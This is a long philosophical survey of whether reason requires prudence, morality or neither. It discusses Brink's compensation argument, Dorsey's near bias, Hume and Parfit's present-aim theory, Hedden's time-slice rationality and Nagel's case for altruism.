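| | Welfare now | Welfare later | Total | Worse period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even life, no sacrifice | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Even life, sacrifice | 5 | 18 | 23 | 5 |
| Declining life, no sacrifice | 20 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Declining life, sacrifice | 15 | 10 | 25 | 10 |

A temporally neutral planner makes the sacrifice in both lives because it raises total welfare. A planner who applies maximin to the periods of his life makes it only in the declining life. A near-biased planner who gives later welfare half weight counts the 8 units as 4 and refuses in both lives. In the even life, he and the maximin planner both refuse, but if they were offered 8 units now for a loss of 5 later, he would accept and the maximin planner would still refuse.

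So temporal impartiality is enough to condemn the spender, who lives well at thirty and will be poor and ill at seventy, but not to show that everyone should give up 5 units for 8. It is also awkward for a self-interest theorist to accept temporal impartiality and go no further, because it treats periods as if they were people. If separate periods deserve equal concern, it is hard to see why separate people don't.

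### The person as agent

Brink therefore also denies that we should assess compensation for anything smaller than a person. Someone who insists that only the present self counts has no good reason to stop at this year's self, or today's, and so will end up with a momentary slice of a person. Such a slice doesn't last long enough to do anything, let alone make a sacrifice and receive the benefit. It also can't have most of the things that make a life go well, such as finishing a worthwhile project, because they take time.

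A presentist might welcome the point that slices never receive compensation, since he thinks the present self never does. But slices also can't act, which is more damaging because a theory of reasons is about what agents should do, and only something that can act is an agent.

The presentist could choose a longer segment, say ten years. But a man of thirty-five belongs to the segment from thirty to forty, the segment from thirty-five to forty-five, and many others. If he makes a sacrifice at thirty-five that benefits him at forty-two, the second segment is compensated and the first isn't. We can't say whether the sacrifice has been compensated unless we know which segment is due compensation, and overlapping segments give no definite answer.

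Brink thinks the whole person, which is the longest segment, is also the one that stands out. He compares a person to a rope and the segments to its overlapping strands. We notice the rope, though we can pick out the strands. Even segments with aims of their own must cooperate, because they share one body. And people usually want to be a certain sort of person and lead a certain sort of life, not just to have certain experiences this decade. We can judge whether they have succeeded only by looking at the whole life.

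The last of these considerations has little force against the spender, who has no such ambition. The others are stronger, but they mostly count against rival views of what the agent is. They make it implausible that the agent is a slice or a ten-year segment, which leaves the person as the natural alternative.

Another difficulty is that, if the agent is a whole person, part of him still lies in the future when he decides. Brink answers by comparing the person to a nation. We say that a nation starts a war or passes a law, although only a few representatives do so. They act for the nation when they serve the interests of its whole population. In the same way, a man's present self can represent the person who will one day be seventy.

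If the person is the agent, as Brink claims, the same person loses 5 units and gains 8, so compensation is automatic. He also needn't follow maximin. A rule that protects the worst-off makes sense when the worst-off is somebody who would otherwise lose out for good, but the man who has a bad year also has the good ones. Strict neutrality therefore depends on Brink's claim, and the other replies don't establish neutrality without it.

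The analogy is weak in one respect, because a politician who robs the treasury betrays an office he accepted, while the spender could say that he never agreed to represent anyone. On the other hand, some philosophers doubt that people have temporal parts, and as Brink notes, that weakens the presentist's position. If there is no separate present self, no one can complain that it gets nothing back.

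### Repayment to someone who wants different things

Compensation is easiest to understand when a person goes on wanting the same things. Brink also considers a woman whose ideals will change. He calls her Before when she makes the choice and After once her ideals have changed. Route A would serve Before's ideals, while route B would serve After's, which Before rejects. If Before takes route B, the same person will get the benefit, but Before may not regard it as one.

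Brink thinks this happens less often than the example suggests. What people come to value depends partly on what they choose, so Before may be able to keep her ideals by acting on them now. If she can't, he thinks the answer depends on what the ideals are worth. If After's ideals are valuable and Before's are worthless, she has objective reason to serve After's, whether or not she sees this yet. If both sets are worthless, she should find a third set.

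The hardest case is a conflict between two valuable ideals. A young athlete may have to give up education and damage her health to excel at her sport, but later she will care about a career that needs both. Under neutrality, she should try to keep both options open. If no compromise can preserve much of both ideals, Brink would let her settle for modest success in each or pursue one fully, provided she chooses it by a method that gives both an equal chance, such as tossing a coin. The coin toss is a little surprising, because people toss coins to be fair to rival claimants, and on Brink's theory there is only one claimant.

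### Dorsey on near bias

Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, accepts temporal neutrality but doesn't think that the compensation argument supports it. He first makes a case for near bias. Most people think that we have stronger reasons to help our friends and children than to help strangers, because of our bonds with them. A person may also have closer bonds with some of his future selves than with others. He will have more to do with his self next month than with his self in forty years, and he will probably still share the nearer self's projects and feel more affection for it. If bonds can justify partiality between people, they might justify some near bias too. Dorsey concludes from this only that near bias would be permissible for people who have these bonds. Someone who felt equally close to all his future selves could remain neutral.

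Podgorski doubts that the usual grounds for partiality apply to our future selves. We may owe our parents something for raising us, but our future selves have done nothing for us. Friends have shared experiences and made implicit promises to one another, but a person has shared no more with their self next month than with their self in forty years. Some goods can come only from a friend or a parent, but pleasure can come from other sources.

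The remaining possible justification for favouring our nearer selves is that we care more about them. If "caring" just means giving more weight to someone's interests, it can't justify giving them that weight, just as favouring people with green eyes doesn't give someone a reason to favour them. If it means something richer, like love, it may well justify partiality, but Podgorski sees little evidence that people love next month's self but not the self of the month after.

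These objections cast doubt on Dorsey's positive case for near bias, but they don't affect his criticism of the compensation argument. He says that the argument begs the question. A man who gives later welfare half weight agrees that he himself will get 8 units later in return for giving up 5 now, but he doesn't think 8 is adequate compensation. He would want more than 10. Insisting that 8 is enough assumes that later welfare has the same weight as present welfare, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

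Dorsey draws a comparison with a parent who can give a benefit to his child or a larger one to a stranger. The parent can admit that the stranger's benefit is larger and still give it less weight, because the size of a benefit doesn't by itself determine how much it should matter to him.

Brink could answer that the near-biased man is judging the repayment from the standpoint of his present self, when he ought to judge it from the standpoint of the whole person. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend on the claim about agency rather than on compensation, and that claim may not be strong enough. A whole person can be the one who acts and benefits without having to care equally about every part of his life. He could accept that all the parts are equally his and still ask why they should matter equally to him today.

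A permissible near bias would also cause problems outside prudence. Sung, in *Time Bias and Altruism*, argues that because we discount our own far future, there is a point beyond which we morally ought to care more about other people's present well-being than about our own future well-being. For example, if a man gives a stranger's present welfare half the weight of his own and discounts his own future at 3% a year, a unit of welfare for the stranger today outweighs a unit for himself more than about 23 years from now. A strict egoist would never reach such a point because he gives the stranger no weight, but most people aren't strict egoists.

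In *A Theory of Prudence*, Dorsey (2021) rejects Brink's defence of neutrality and several others, then offers his own. It draws on attitudes people take towards their own past and future selves, which resemble the gratitude and resentment they feel towards other people. He argues that time-biased people end up with unsavoury attitudes towards goods at different times, which an acceptable theory of prudence shouldn't permit. Such an argument might use the example of the spender, who at seventy may bitterly resent what he did at thirty. If his near bias was permissible then, his younger self did nothing that warrants resentment, yet it seems callous to tell him so.

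This argument has the advantage of not starting by measuring present and future welfare on the same scale. But a defender of near bias may deny that the attitudes are unsavoury. He can say that if it was reasonable at thirty to care less about being seventy, the old man's resentment is understandable but mistaken. Anyone who already finds the spender's indifference shocking will disagree, and it isn't clear that the argument can persuade anyone else. Dorsey also allows that a person may have reasons concerning himself that don't come from prudence, so even a successful defence of neutrality wouldn't show that it always settles what he should do about his own future.

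### Sacrifices that nobody repays

Even if the compensation argument justifies prudence, it may not show that reason doesn't require morality. The argument draws on ideas from Nozick and Rawls, who were arguing about something else. Nozick concluded that nobody is entitled to force an uncompensated sacrifice on a person, but that person could still have excellent reason to make the sacrifice freely. Rawls took the distinction between persons seriously in order to work out what justice requires of them, so he can hardly have thought that it released them from justice.

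Brink says that critics of utilitarianism concluded that we need independent principles for distributing benefits between people, principles that each person affected could accept. This suggests that morality needs a different justification from prudence, not that it has none. For example, a man who wants his loan back usually argues that the money is his, not that the borrower will gain by repaying it. If his ownership of the money gives the borrower a reason to pay, that reason doesn't depend on the borrower being compensated.

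The egoist will answer that only a benefit to the agent can justify a loss to the agent. A neutralist denies this. He thinks the stranger's gain of 8 units justifies the agent's loss of 5, because it doesn't matter who gets the benefit. So Dorsey's complaint has a counterpart here. Just as the compensation argument assumes, against the near-biased man, that later benefits count in full, it assumes, against the neutralist, that other people's benefits don't count. The argument identifies a real difference between persons and times, which makes the self-interest theory less arbitrary than the parity argument suggests, but it doesn't show that this difference decides what anyone has reason to do.

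The egoist's principle, that a sacrifice is rational only when the agent gets enough back, also implies that the man who gives up 5 units for a stranger is irrational, just as he would be if he threw them away. Most people think reason permits him to help and permits him not to. Podgorski makes a similar point against arguments that treat self-interest as a requirement of reason. People who care about others don't strike us as irrational, and neither does someone who accepts a worse life in order to create beautiful art. But if reason requires only *some* concern for one's own good, the near-biased man can meet the requirement, because he cares about his old age to some extent, even though he cares more about today.

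One might try to avoid this by treating prudence and morality as separate standpoints, each with its own requirements. Brown, in *A Plea for Prudence*, calls this view normative pluralism and contrasts it with monism, on which practical reason is a single standpoint that includes prudential considerations among others. For a pluralist, the compensation argument shows at most that prudence doesn't require anyone to help a stranger for nothing, which few people have ever denied. The pluralist still has to say what a person ought to do, taking all the standpoints together.

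For a monist, it is doubtful whether prudence has a separate system of demands. Brown remarks that a person may have reasons to travel the Trans-Siberian Railway, but nobody expects there to be a Trans-Siberian Railway rationality. He argues only that writers on prudence tend to assume pluralism without saying so, not that monism is true. If monism is true, the woman who hears her neighbour through the wall only has to decide what she has most reason to do. The fact that she will never get her night's sleep back counts against getting up, but it has no bearing on whether her neighbour's pain counts in favour.

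## The view that reason requires neither

For a follower of Hume, the neighbour's pain gives the woman next door a reason to get up only if she cares about it, or about something else that getting up would achieve. Likewise, the spender's misery at seventy gives him a reason to save only if he cares about it. Neither of them cares, so neither is irrational. Most people already accept this about the woman, but on this view they are mistaken in thinking the spender irrational.

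### Hume on the lesser good

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that he wouldn't be going against reason if he cared more about a scratch on his finger than about the end of the world, or if he ruined himself completely to spare a stranger slight discomfort. He then turned to prudence, and said the same about preferring "my own acknowledged lesser good" to a greater one (quoted in Parfit, *Reasons and Persons*, 1984). "Acknowledged" rules out ignorance, so Hume meant people like the spender, who knows that his spree will do him more harm than good.

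Hume thought reasoning concerns only beliefs, and so truth and falsity. Since a desire can't be false, it can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. A man who saves nothing because he wrongly expects a large inheritance is open to criticism on this view, but the spender has no such expectation. Hume held that reason can neither justify nor condemn the spender's way of life, though he wasn't recommending it.

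On the instrumental view of rationality, reason's role is to find the means to what a person wants, and concern for one's own future is one want among many. MacIntosh (2001) points out in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* that, on Hume's view, the desires that determine what is rational can differ between people and change within one person over time.

A Humean can still talk about what prudence requires. Podgorski suggests that the Humean will understand it as a conditional norm, about what it makes sense to do if one's own good is all one wants. Similarly, we could call a chess move "competitively rational" for someone who wants to win, but a father who lets his daughter beat him isn't making a mistake, because he doesn't want to win.

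### What expected-utility theory leaves open

Expected-utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. It starts from an agent's preferences between outcomes, and between gambles on those outcomes, and places four conditions on them:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if he prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to him as B.
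- Independence: if he prefers A to B, he also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.

If his preferences meet these conditions, we can assign each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, so that he always prefers the gamble with the higher

expected utility = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on.

These numbers represent his preferences, whatever those preferences are about, and don't measure his welfare. Parfit warns that some writers define maximising one's "utility" as doing whatever best fulfils one's present desires, which makes it trivially true that everyone pursues his own interest.

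The spree described earlier gives a man 10 units of welfare now and takes away 25 when he is seventy. He could also help his neighbour, which would lower his welfare by 2 units and raise hers by 9. Here are four possible agents, with the change in utility each assigns to the two acts.

| What he cares about | Spree | Helping | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own present welfare | +10 | −2 | Spends, doesn't help |
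| His own welfare at all times | −15 | −2 | Saves, doesn't help |
| His own and his neighbour's present welfare | +10 | +7 | Spends, helps |
| His own and his neighbour's welfare at all times | −15 | +7 | Saves, helps |

All four agents can satisfy every condition. If the man has only an 80% chance of reaching seventy, the agents in the second and fourth rows change −15 to −10, and the other two change nothing. So the theory determines how an agent should allow for uncertainty about what he cares about, but not what he should care about.

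This doesn't show that Hume was right. A self-interest theorist can accept all four conditions and add that only the second row's utilities are rational, and a utilitarian can say the same about the fourth row's. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, thinks the theory isn't very informative even about means and ends, because it applies only to people whose preferences are already complete and coherent, and nobody has such preferences. It also leaves out the deliberation by which someone might come to have them. If the spender ever began to wonder about being seventy, most of his real difficulties would arise in that deliberation.

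### Three versions of the present-aim theory

Parfit developed Hume's idea into the present-aim theory and distinguished three versions of it.

1. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires. Stronger desires count for more, though several weaker ones together can outweigh the strongest. Desires for mere means don't count separately.
2. On the deliberative version, what matters is what he would want, at the time of acting, after "ideal deliberation", that is, if he knew the relevant facts, was thinking clearly and was free from distorting influences.
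3. On the critical version, some desires are irrational in themselves, and reason may require others. If a person knows the facts, thinks clearly and has no irrational set of desires, he has most reason to do what would best fulfil those of his present desires that aren't irrational.

"Present" describes when a person has a desire, not what the desire is about, so the theory differs from presentism, which Parfit calls the Egoism of the Present. He illustrates the difference with a version of presentism on which only the quality of one's present state of mind matters. Suppose a man in agony can either endure it for one more minute, after which it will end for ever, or press a button that stops it at once but brings it back a few minutes later for fifty years. This version of presentism implies that he must press the button, which Parfit calls absurd. On the instrumental version of the present-aim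 theory, he should press it only if that is what he most wants.

If the spender, who already knows the facts and is thinking clearly, still doesn't care about his future, the deliberative version gives the same answer as the instrumental one. A man who fully understood what it is like to be poor and ill at seventy might start to care. Many people go further and assume that anyone who knew the facts and thought clearly would most want whatever was best for himself in the long run. Parfit replies that this is trivial if we refuse to call anyone with other priorities a clear thinker, and otherwise false, because some clear-headed people want above all to do their duty, even at their own expense.

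In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit pressed this point against all theories that base reasons on desires. *Parfit's "Agony Argument"* (2011) describes a case in which he imagined that a future event would cause him a period of agony, that he had no desire to avoid it even after ideal deliberation, and that the agony wouldn't interfere with anything else he wanted. A Humean has to say that he would have no reason to avoid the agony. The paper calls the assumption that agony wouldn't interfere with his other desires somewhat implausible, and it probably is, since agony interferes with almost everything. But even if such people would be rare, they could still have a reason to avoid the agony.

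Parfit preferred the critical version. He thought Hume had overlooked that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire can be irrational because it gives no reason to act. When I help someone, my reason is normally that she needs help, not that I want to help her. Parfit concluded that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, such as future pain that one won't enjoy, learn from or otherwise benefit from. He made an exception for simple likes and dislikes, such as his own love of cold showers. He also used "irrational" broadly, for anything open to rational criticism, and treated it as a matter of degree.

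The critical version need not hold that reason requires neither prudence nor morality. Parfit left it open whether reason requires everyone to care about morality and other people's needs, and he said one could add a requirement to care equally about all parts of one's own life, provided that this needn't be one's dominant concern. Someone who adds both requirements thinks reason demands some prudence and some morality. Pettit and Smith (1997), in *Parfit's P*, describe the present-aim theory as a class of theories and note that Parfit rejects some critical versions but leaves several open. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a verdict on the spender, because he is irrational on some of the remaining versions and not on others.

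Adams (1989) makes a related complaint in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*. He agrees with Parfit that ultimate aims can be irrational, but finds little in Parfit's book that helps to develop plausible general criteria for identifying which ones are.

Parfit did commit himself to the negative claim that concern for one's own interests isn't supremely rational. In his example, he chooses a painful death that saves several other people, though the rest of his life would have been well worth living and he would have felt no remorse about letting them die. He cares about his own survival but cares more about theirs. Parfit thinks this desire, like an artist's desire to create a masterpiece, is no less rational than self-interest. Adams considers this Parfit's best objection to the self-interest theory, but notes that it is a bare appeal to intuition and that Parfit himself later said it hardly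 deserved to be called an argument. It gives the spender little support, because he isn't giving up his old age to create a masterpiece or save anyone's life.

### Reasons that hold for one person at one time

A self-interest theorist can reply that the force of a reason extends over time. At seventy the spender will have a strong reason to want money. On this view, since he will have this reason, he has it now, so he ought to save.

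Parfit denies that this reply can support the self-interest theory. The neighbour has a strong reason to want her pain to stop, but the self-interest theorist doesn't conclude that the woman next door to her has this reason too. Since he thinks one person can have a reason that others lack, he has to explain why a reason someone has at one time must also be a reason for that person at other times. Someone deciding what to do asks "What should I do now?", which refers to a time as well as to a person. If the reason to relieve the neighbour's pain can be hers alone, then the man may have a reason to avoid poverty only when he is seventy.

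This applies the parity argument to the force of reasons rather than to the badness of pains, and again it only puts the burden of explanation on the self-interest theorist.

Adams rejects the self-interest theory, but he doesn't see why those who find it plausible should need an argument for giving importance to one relation and not to another. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for doing so. If Parfit may rely on intuition here, the self-interest theorist may do the same.

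Every argument has to stop somewhere, but hardly anyone disputes that pain matters more than the smell of eucalyptus. The spender and Proximus both dispute the importance of later pains, and the self-interest theorist wants to show that they are mistaken. Adams's point does help someone who only wants to keep believing the self-interest theory, since he can do so without a special argument, just as the Humean can keep rejecting it.

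### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational concern is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about time or about who will suffer, and he knows that Tuesday is just a calendar convention. Parfit says this man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

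Parfit gives two more realistic examples. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another man gives generously to victims of fires and floods within a mile of his home but cares little about victims a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit thinks both men are irrational because they draw an arbitrary line. He is less sure about someone whose concern fades gradually with distance in time, since "it is further in the future" is perhaps a defensible reason for caring less now about a pain.

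In discussing the man with the one-mile limit, Parfit adds that someone with no concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational. If the same is true of times, then the man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational, while a man who ignores his whole future may not be. This sounds strange, since the first man looks after himself properly six days a week, but it follows because a rule against arbitrary lines applies to the pattern of a person's concern and not to its amount. The spender would break the rule if his concern stopped on his sixtieth birthday, but not if it faded steadily to nothing.

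It is harder to say why the rule should hold. Podgorski simplifies the example by taking away the difference between future and past. His character Garfield, the man who would give up an anaesthetic to avoid pain on a Monday, minds pain on past Mondays as well as future ones. Podgorski then considers who can consistently call Garfield irrational:

- Humeans can't, because they think basic preferences don't need reasons, and Garfield's preferences don't conflict with one another as they would if he preferred apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples.
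- Some philosophers accept that there are reasons for desires but think it permissible to want things on rationally neutral grounds, much as an act is morally permissible when there are no moral reasons for or against it.
- Others think that people have reason to satisfy their desires, whatever these are. On their view, Garfield's hatred of pain on Mondays itself gives him a reason to prefer Tuesdays.

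According to Podgorski, the philosophers best placed to criticise Garfield hold that rationality requires our desires to correspond to what is valuable, and that what is valuable doesn't depend too closely on our desires. But they will find it difficult to criticise Garfield without also criticising the spender and the woman next door. If pain on a Monday is bad whatever Garfield wants, then poverty at seventy is presumably bad whatever the spender wants, and the neighbour's pain is bad whatever the woman next door wants.

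A compromise may be possible. The spender gets a spree in exchange for his later misery, but the man who ignores Tuesdays chooses extra suffering and gets nothing for it. One could hold that it is irrational to accept a greater pain for nothing, but not to accept it for the sake of a smaller present good. Reason would then require only minimal prudence, which the spender may have. By the same standard, it would require only minimal charity, so it would be irrational to let a neighbour suffer when one could help without giving anything up.

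### Time-slice rationality

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden approaches the subject by asking what people ought to believe. He compares Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence, with a conference of physicists who favour different interpretations. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't, which might suggest that a person must coordinate his beliefs with his own beliefs at other times, though not with other people's.

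Hedden rejects this conclusion. He thinks the physicists may disagree only because they have different evidence, and that if they had the same evidence, as Frank does all day, they too would have to agree. He defends two principles:

- Synchronicity: what attitudes you ought to have at a time doesn't directly depend on what attitudes you have at other times.
- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role, in determining what attitudes you ought to have, as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

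In one of his arguments, Hedden imagines a teletransporter that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden points out that we can know what the Los Angeles copy should believe without settling this, because her present evidence is enough. His other argument is that being rational means thinking sensibly given one's perspective on the world, and a person's perspective consists of her present mental state. Past attitudes can matter only through their effects on that state.

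These arguments are about belief, and the first becomes weaker when applied to prudence. Evidence bears on the truth of a claim no matter who holds it. But a self-interest theorist thinks it matters a great deal whether the person who will be poor at seventy is me.

In his book *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Hedden extended the view to action and preference. His summary of the book (Hedden 2017) says that, for rational evaluation, a person's earlier and later selves are related in the same kind of way as two distinct agents. Lenman illustrates one consequence with a variation on Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman. The nobleman gives money to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in his old age. The gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept his money, yet each gift may have been rational when he made it. Hedden replies that the "ought" of rationality doesn't apply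 to sequences of actions. He adds that stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful, but a person isn't irrational for lacking them.

Other philosophers have tried to find some rational requirements that link different times. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argued that there are norms for processes such as reasoning, which take time. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, answered that any such norms derive from more basic ones that hold at a single time. According to *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), a theory of rationality needs at least one norm across time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. This norm would apply to a woman who has decided to save for her old age but hasn't worked out how. It wouldn't require the spender to make a plan. Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, quotes Hedden as still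 attributing rationality to the time slice rather than to the person who lasts through time.

Time-slice rationality doesn't by itself imply that prudence is optional, because a requirement that applies to a man at thirty can be about his life at seventy. Hedden accepts Parfit's argument about future Tuesdays and rejects Hume's view of desires. He thinks that, on given evidence, only one set of ultimate preferences is rational, and that an ideally rational agent would be certain which of two possible worlds was better. Lenman calls the argument for this "breathtakingly quick and dirty". If it succeeds, an ideally rational agent should aim to make the whole world as good as possible, and both the spender and the woman who stays in bed would be irrational. So Hedden's two principles fit the view that reason requires neither prudence nor morality only if one combines them with Hume's view of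 desires.

Lenman also doubts that practical reason is about moments. For Aristotle, its goal is a flourishing life, which nobody has or lacks at an instant. Lenman suggests that even Hume may have wanted a life he could survey as a whole and approve of.

### The man who ruins his own old age

The main objection to the combined view is that it can't fault the spender, whose reasoning is in perfect order by its standards.

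A Humean will answer that there are few such people. Most of us care now about being poor later, and on the instrumental view that concern gives us real reasons to save. Someone who wants a comfortable old age more than a new car, knows he can't have both, and buys the car anyway is failing to take the means to what he most wants. This answer probably covers most of what people call imprudence, and it explains why the spender seems strange, since we imagine ourselves in his position with our own concern for the future intact. But on this view the reason to save is only as strong as the present concern. A man who cares very little about what happens to him at seventy has very little reason to save, even if he will be extremely miserable then.

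The Humean can also say that people can be at fault without being irrational. A review of *Reasons without Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses a student, Capricious Carrie, who keeps changing her mind about what to study and so never gets her degree. On any given day, her choice of subject fits her wish for a degree. The reviewer suggests that she may lack decisiveness rather than rationality. Someone who wants to give up smoking but always gives in to the next cigarette may likewise lack the ability to delay gratification. The spender could have a fault of character, or a moral fault, without reasoning badly.

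This is reasonable, but the Humean still has to explain why the spender's indifference is a fault. Carrie and the smoker fail to get something they want, so their traits are bad for them by their own standards. The spender, however, gets exactly what he wants at thirty. If his indifference is still a fault, it must be because his old age deserves more concern than he gives it, and then he seems to have a reason to save after all. A Humean can avoid this by saying that calling the spender imprudent expresses our disapproval of him and doesn't report a reason he has missed. The Humean can say the same about calling the woman next door callous. This treats the two cases alike, but it leaves the Humean with no answer if either of them asks why they should care what we disapprove of.

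## Nagel's view that the case for prudence extends to other people

Thomas Nagel thought the spender and the woman next door make much the same mistake. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he first argued that a person's future reasons count for him now, whatever he currently wants, and then argued in a similar way that other people's reasons count for him too. By "altruism" he meant a willingness to act on other people's interests without an ulterior motive.

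### Reasons without dates

Nagel thought that a reason someone will have in the future can already be a reason to prepare. In his example, which Piper describes in the chapter *Nagel's Internalism*, a woman is going to Italy next summer. She will have a good reason to speak Italian there, but she won't be able to unless she starts lessons now. Humeans can agree that she should take lessons if she now wants to speak Italian next summer. Nagel thought she should take them even if she has no such desire now.

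He accepted that she will want to learn Italian if she takes lessons for this reason. But he thought a desire can result from recognising a reason, and he called such desires "motivated". Hunger, by contrast, simply comes over a person.

*Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction* quotes Nagel's formal definition of a reason from *The Possibility of Altruism*. Nagel treated a reason as a predicate, R, that can apply to events. Whenever R applies to an event, any person has some reason to promote that event, though other reasons may outweigh it. Suppose the event is the traveller's speaking Italian next summer, and R applies to whatever would help her get by abroad. The definition doesn't specify when a person has the reason, so she has reason to promote her speaking Italian whenever she can, and taking lessons now is one way to do it.

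A definition can't settle the dispute, because a Humean could write a different one in which people have reasons only at particular times. Nagel therefore pointed to what follows if reasons depend on present desires. He considered a case in which only the traveller's wants could give her a reason to speak Italian.

| Wants now to speak it next summer | Will want to when she is there | Reason for lessons, if reasons are present desires | Reason for lessons, on Nagel's view |
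|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |

Nagel thought the Humean answers in the second and third rows were absurd. According to MacIntosh, Nagel added that, on the Humean view, a person could even have reason to do something now that she expects to have reason to undo later.

For the third row, Nagel imagined someone who suddenly wants to become a policeman when he turns thirty-five, but doesn't expect to still want this by then or to have any other reason for it. Nagel said we would regard such a desire as a "nervous symptom". He also described a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) points out that Humeans can't simply dismiss present desires about the future, because their own account of prudence depends on them. The paper defends the Humean view that these desires give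 reasons, and argues that this view can still account for prudence.

### Dissociation from other times

Nagel also tried to explain what goes wrong in a person who recognises only present reasons. In July the traveller will judge that she has reason to speak Italian now. According to Nagel, this judgement and the fact that it is July together imply that there is reason for her to speak Italian in July, a judgement that does not contain "now".

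Suppose that in January she doesn't accept that her July reason justifies anything. She can predict that she will have it, but she treats it as a fact about July that doesn't concern her. In July, she will take the same reason to justify acting. Nagel thought that such a person is dissociated from her life at other times and fails to see the present as one time among others that are equally real.

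The spender would probably deny the charge of dissociation. He believes that his seventieth year will come and that his misery will be real. If he didn't, Hume could criticise him for having a false belief. Nagel must mean that the spender's practical attitude doesn't fit these beliefs, but the spender can reply that he sees no conflict between believing in a future pain and not caring about it now. Calling his indifference dissociation describes it well but doesn't prove that it is a mistake. The traveller is better evidence for Nagel, because it is hard to believe she has no reason to take lessons.

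Philosophers still disagree about cases like the spender's. According to *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, most accept that a person in agony has a reason to try to stop it, but they disagree about whether he must have a reason beforehand to prevent it.

Piper accepts that reasons are timeless, but she thinks a timeless reason can't make anyone act unless they have some thought, belief or expectation about it at the time. This is a problem for Nagel because he thought reasons must be able to motivate people. However, he could reply that the traveller only needs to believe that summer is coming, and a belief isn't a desire. Piper's point is also more about why people act than about whether they are irrational if they don't.

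### MacIntosh's defence of desires

MacIntosh replies that if reasons depend on present desires, prudence is already rational in every case where it should be. He thinks Nagel has a case only if a person's present and future reasons can conflict while rationality requires her to accommodate both, and he argues that this never happens to a rational person.

MacIntosh argues that a rational person should keep or replace her values depending on which would better achieve what she values now. If she most wants to collect peaches, she should keep wanting this, because the desire leads her to collect them. If peaches become extinct, the desire is useless and she may decide to become a philosopher instead. Her new ambition doesn't conflict with the old one, because she can no longer do anything about peaches. Other values simply arise as she matures, and these may conflict with what she wanted before.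 MacIntosh thinks she should then act on the old value while she has it and on the new one afterwards, so she never has to serve both at once.

He allows that future desires can matter now in three ways:

- A person may want her future desires to be satisfied, and this is a present desire.
- She may have to satisfy a future desire to get what she wants now. Someone who wants to write later has reason to buy food before she is hungry.
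- A future desire may get in her way. A student who wants a very demanding career may foresee that she will want children and that this will probably ruin it. She should then train for a less demanding career, treating her later desire like a force of nature.

None of these necessarily gives the spender a reason to save, and MacIntosh accepts such results. He thinks requiring more prudence would disrespect a person's present and future reasons. So he may have shown that the desire theory is consistent, but Nagel can still call its conclusion about the spender absurd.

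MacIntosh also argues that reasons can't all be timeless. He uses Gregory Kavka's example of a leader who wants to minimise harm and can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by forming a sincere desire to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill huge numbers of people for nothing. On Nagel's view, the leader has reason to form this desire because forming it prevents harm, but the desire is irrational because it is a desire for something bad. MacIntosh concludes that Nagel has two conflicting tests of whether to form the desire.

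A defender of Nagel could say that the only test of whether to form the desire is whether forming it does good. It can be rational to give oneself an irrational desire, just as it can be reasonable to take a drug knowing it will cloud one's judgement. MacIntosh considers a similar answer and objects that the leader would still have a duty to keep his original, harmless desires. But this follows only if people must always avoid having irrational desires, and Nagel needn't accept that.

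### The step from times to persons

In the second half of his argument, Nagel distinguished subjective from objective reasons. Suppose any agent has a reason to promote her own happiness. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains that this gives you a reason to promote your happiness and me a reason to promote mine, but gives neither of us a reason to help the other. Nagel called such reasons subjective. If instead any agent has a reason to promote *any* person's happiness, you and I each have a reason to promote both your happiness and mine. Nagel called these reasons objective, and philosophers now usually call them agent-neutral.

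An egoist needn't make an exception of himself. He can say that everyone should pursue his own happiness, so Nagel can't accuse him of applying a principle inconsistently. Nagel accused him of dissociation instead. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person who judges that he has a reason to act accepts a justification for acting, and this can move him to act.
2. He can think about himself impersonally, as one person among others who are equally real, without considering which of them he is.
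3. He must be able to make the same judgement about his reasons from this impersonal standpoint, and it must still involve accepting a justification.
4. If his reasons are all subjective, he can't do this. He can see that a certain man has a reason to relieve his own pain, but he has no justification for wanting the pain to stop until he adds "and I am that man".
5. So he doesn't fully recognise that he is just one person among others. Nagel compared this to solipsism, the belief that one's own mind is the only one.
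6. To avoid it, he must accept reasons that don't depend on who he is. These give everyone a reason to relieve his pain, and give him a reason to relieve theirs.

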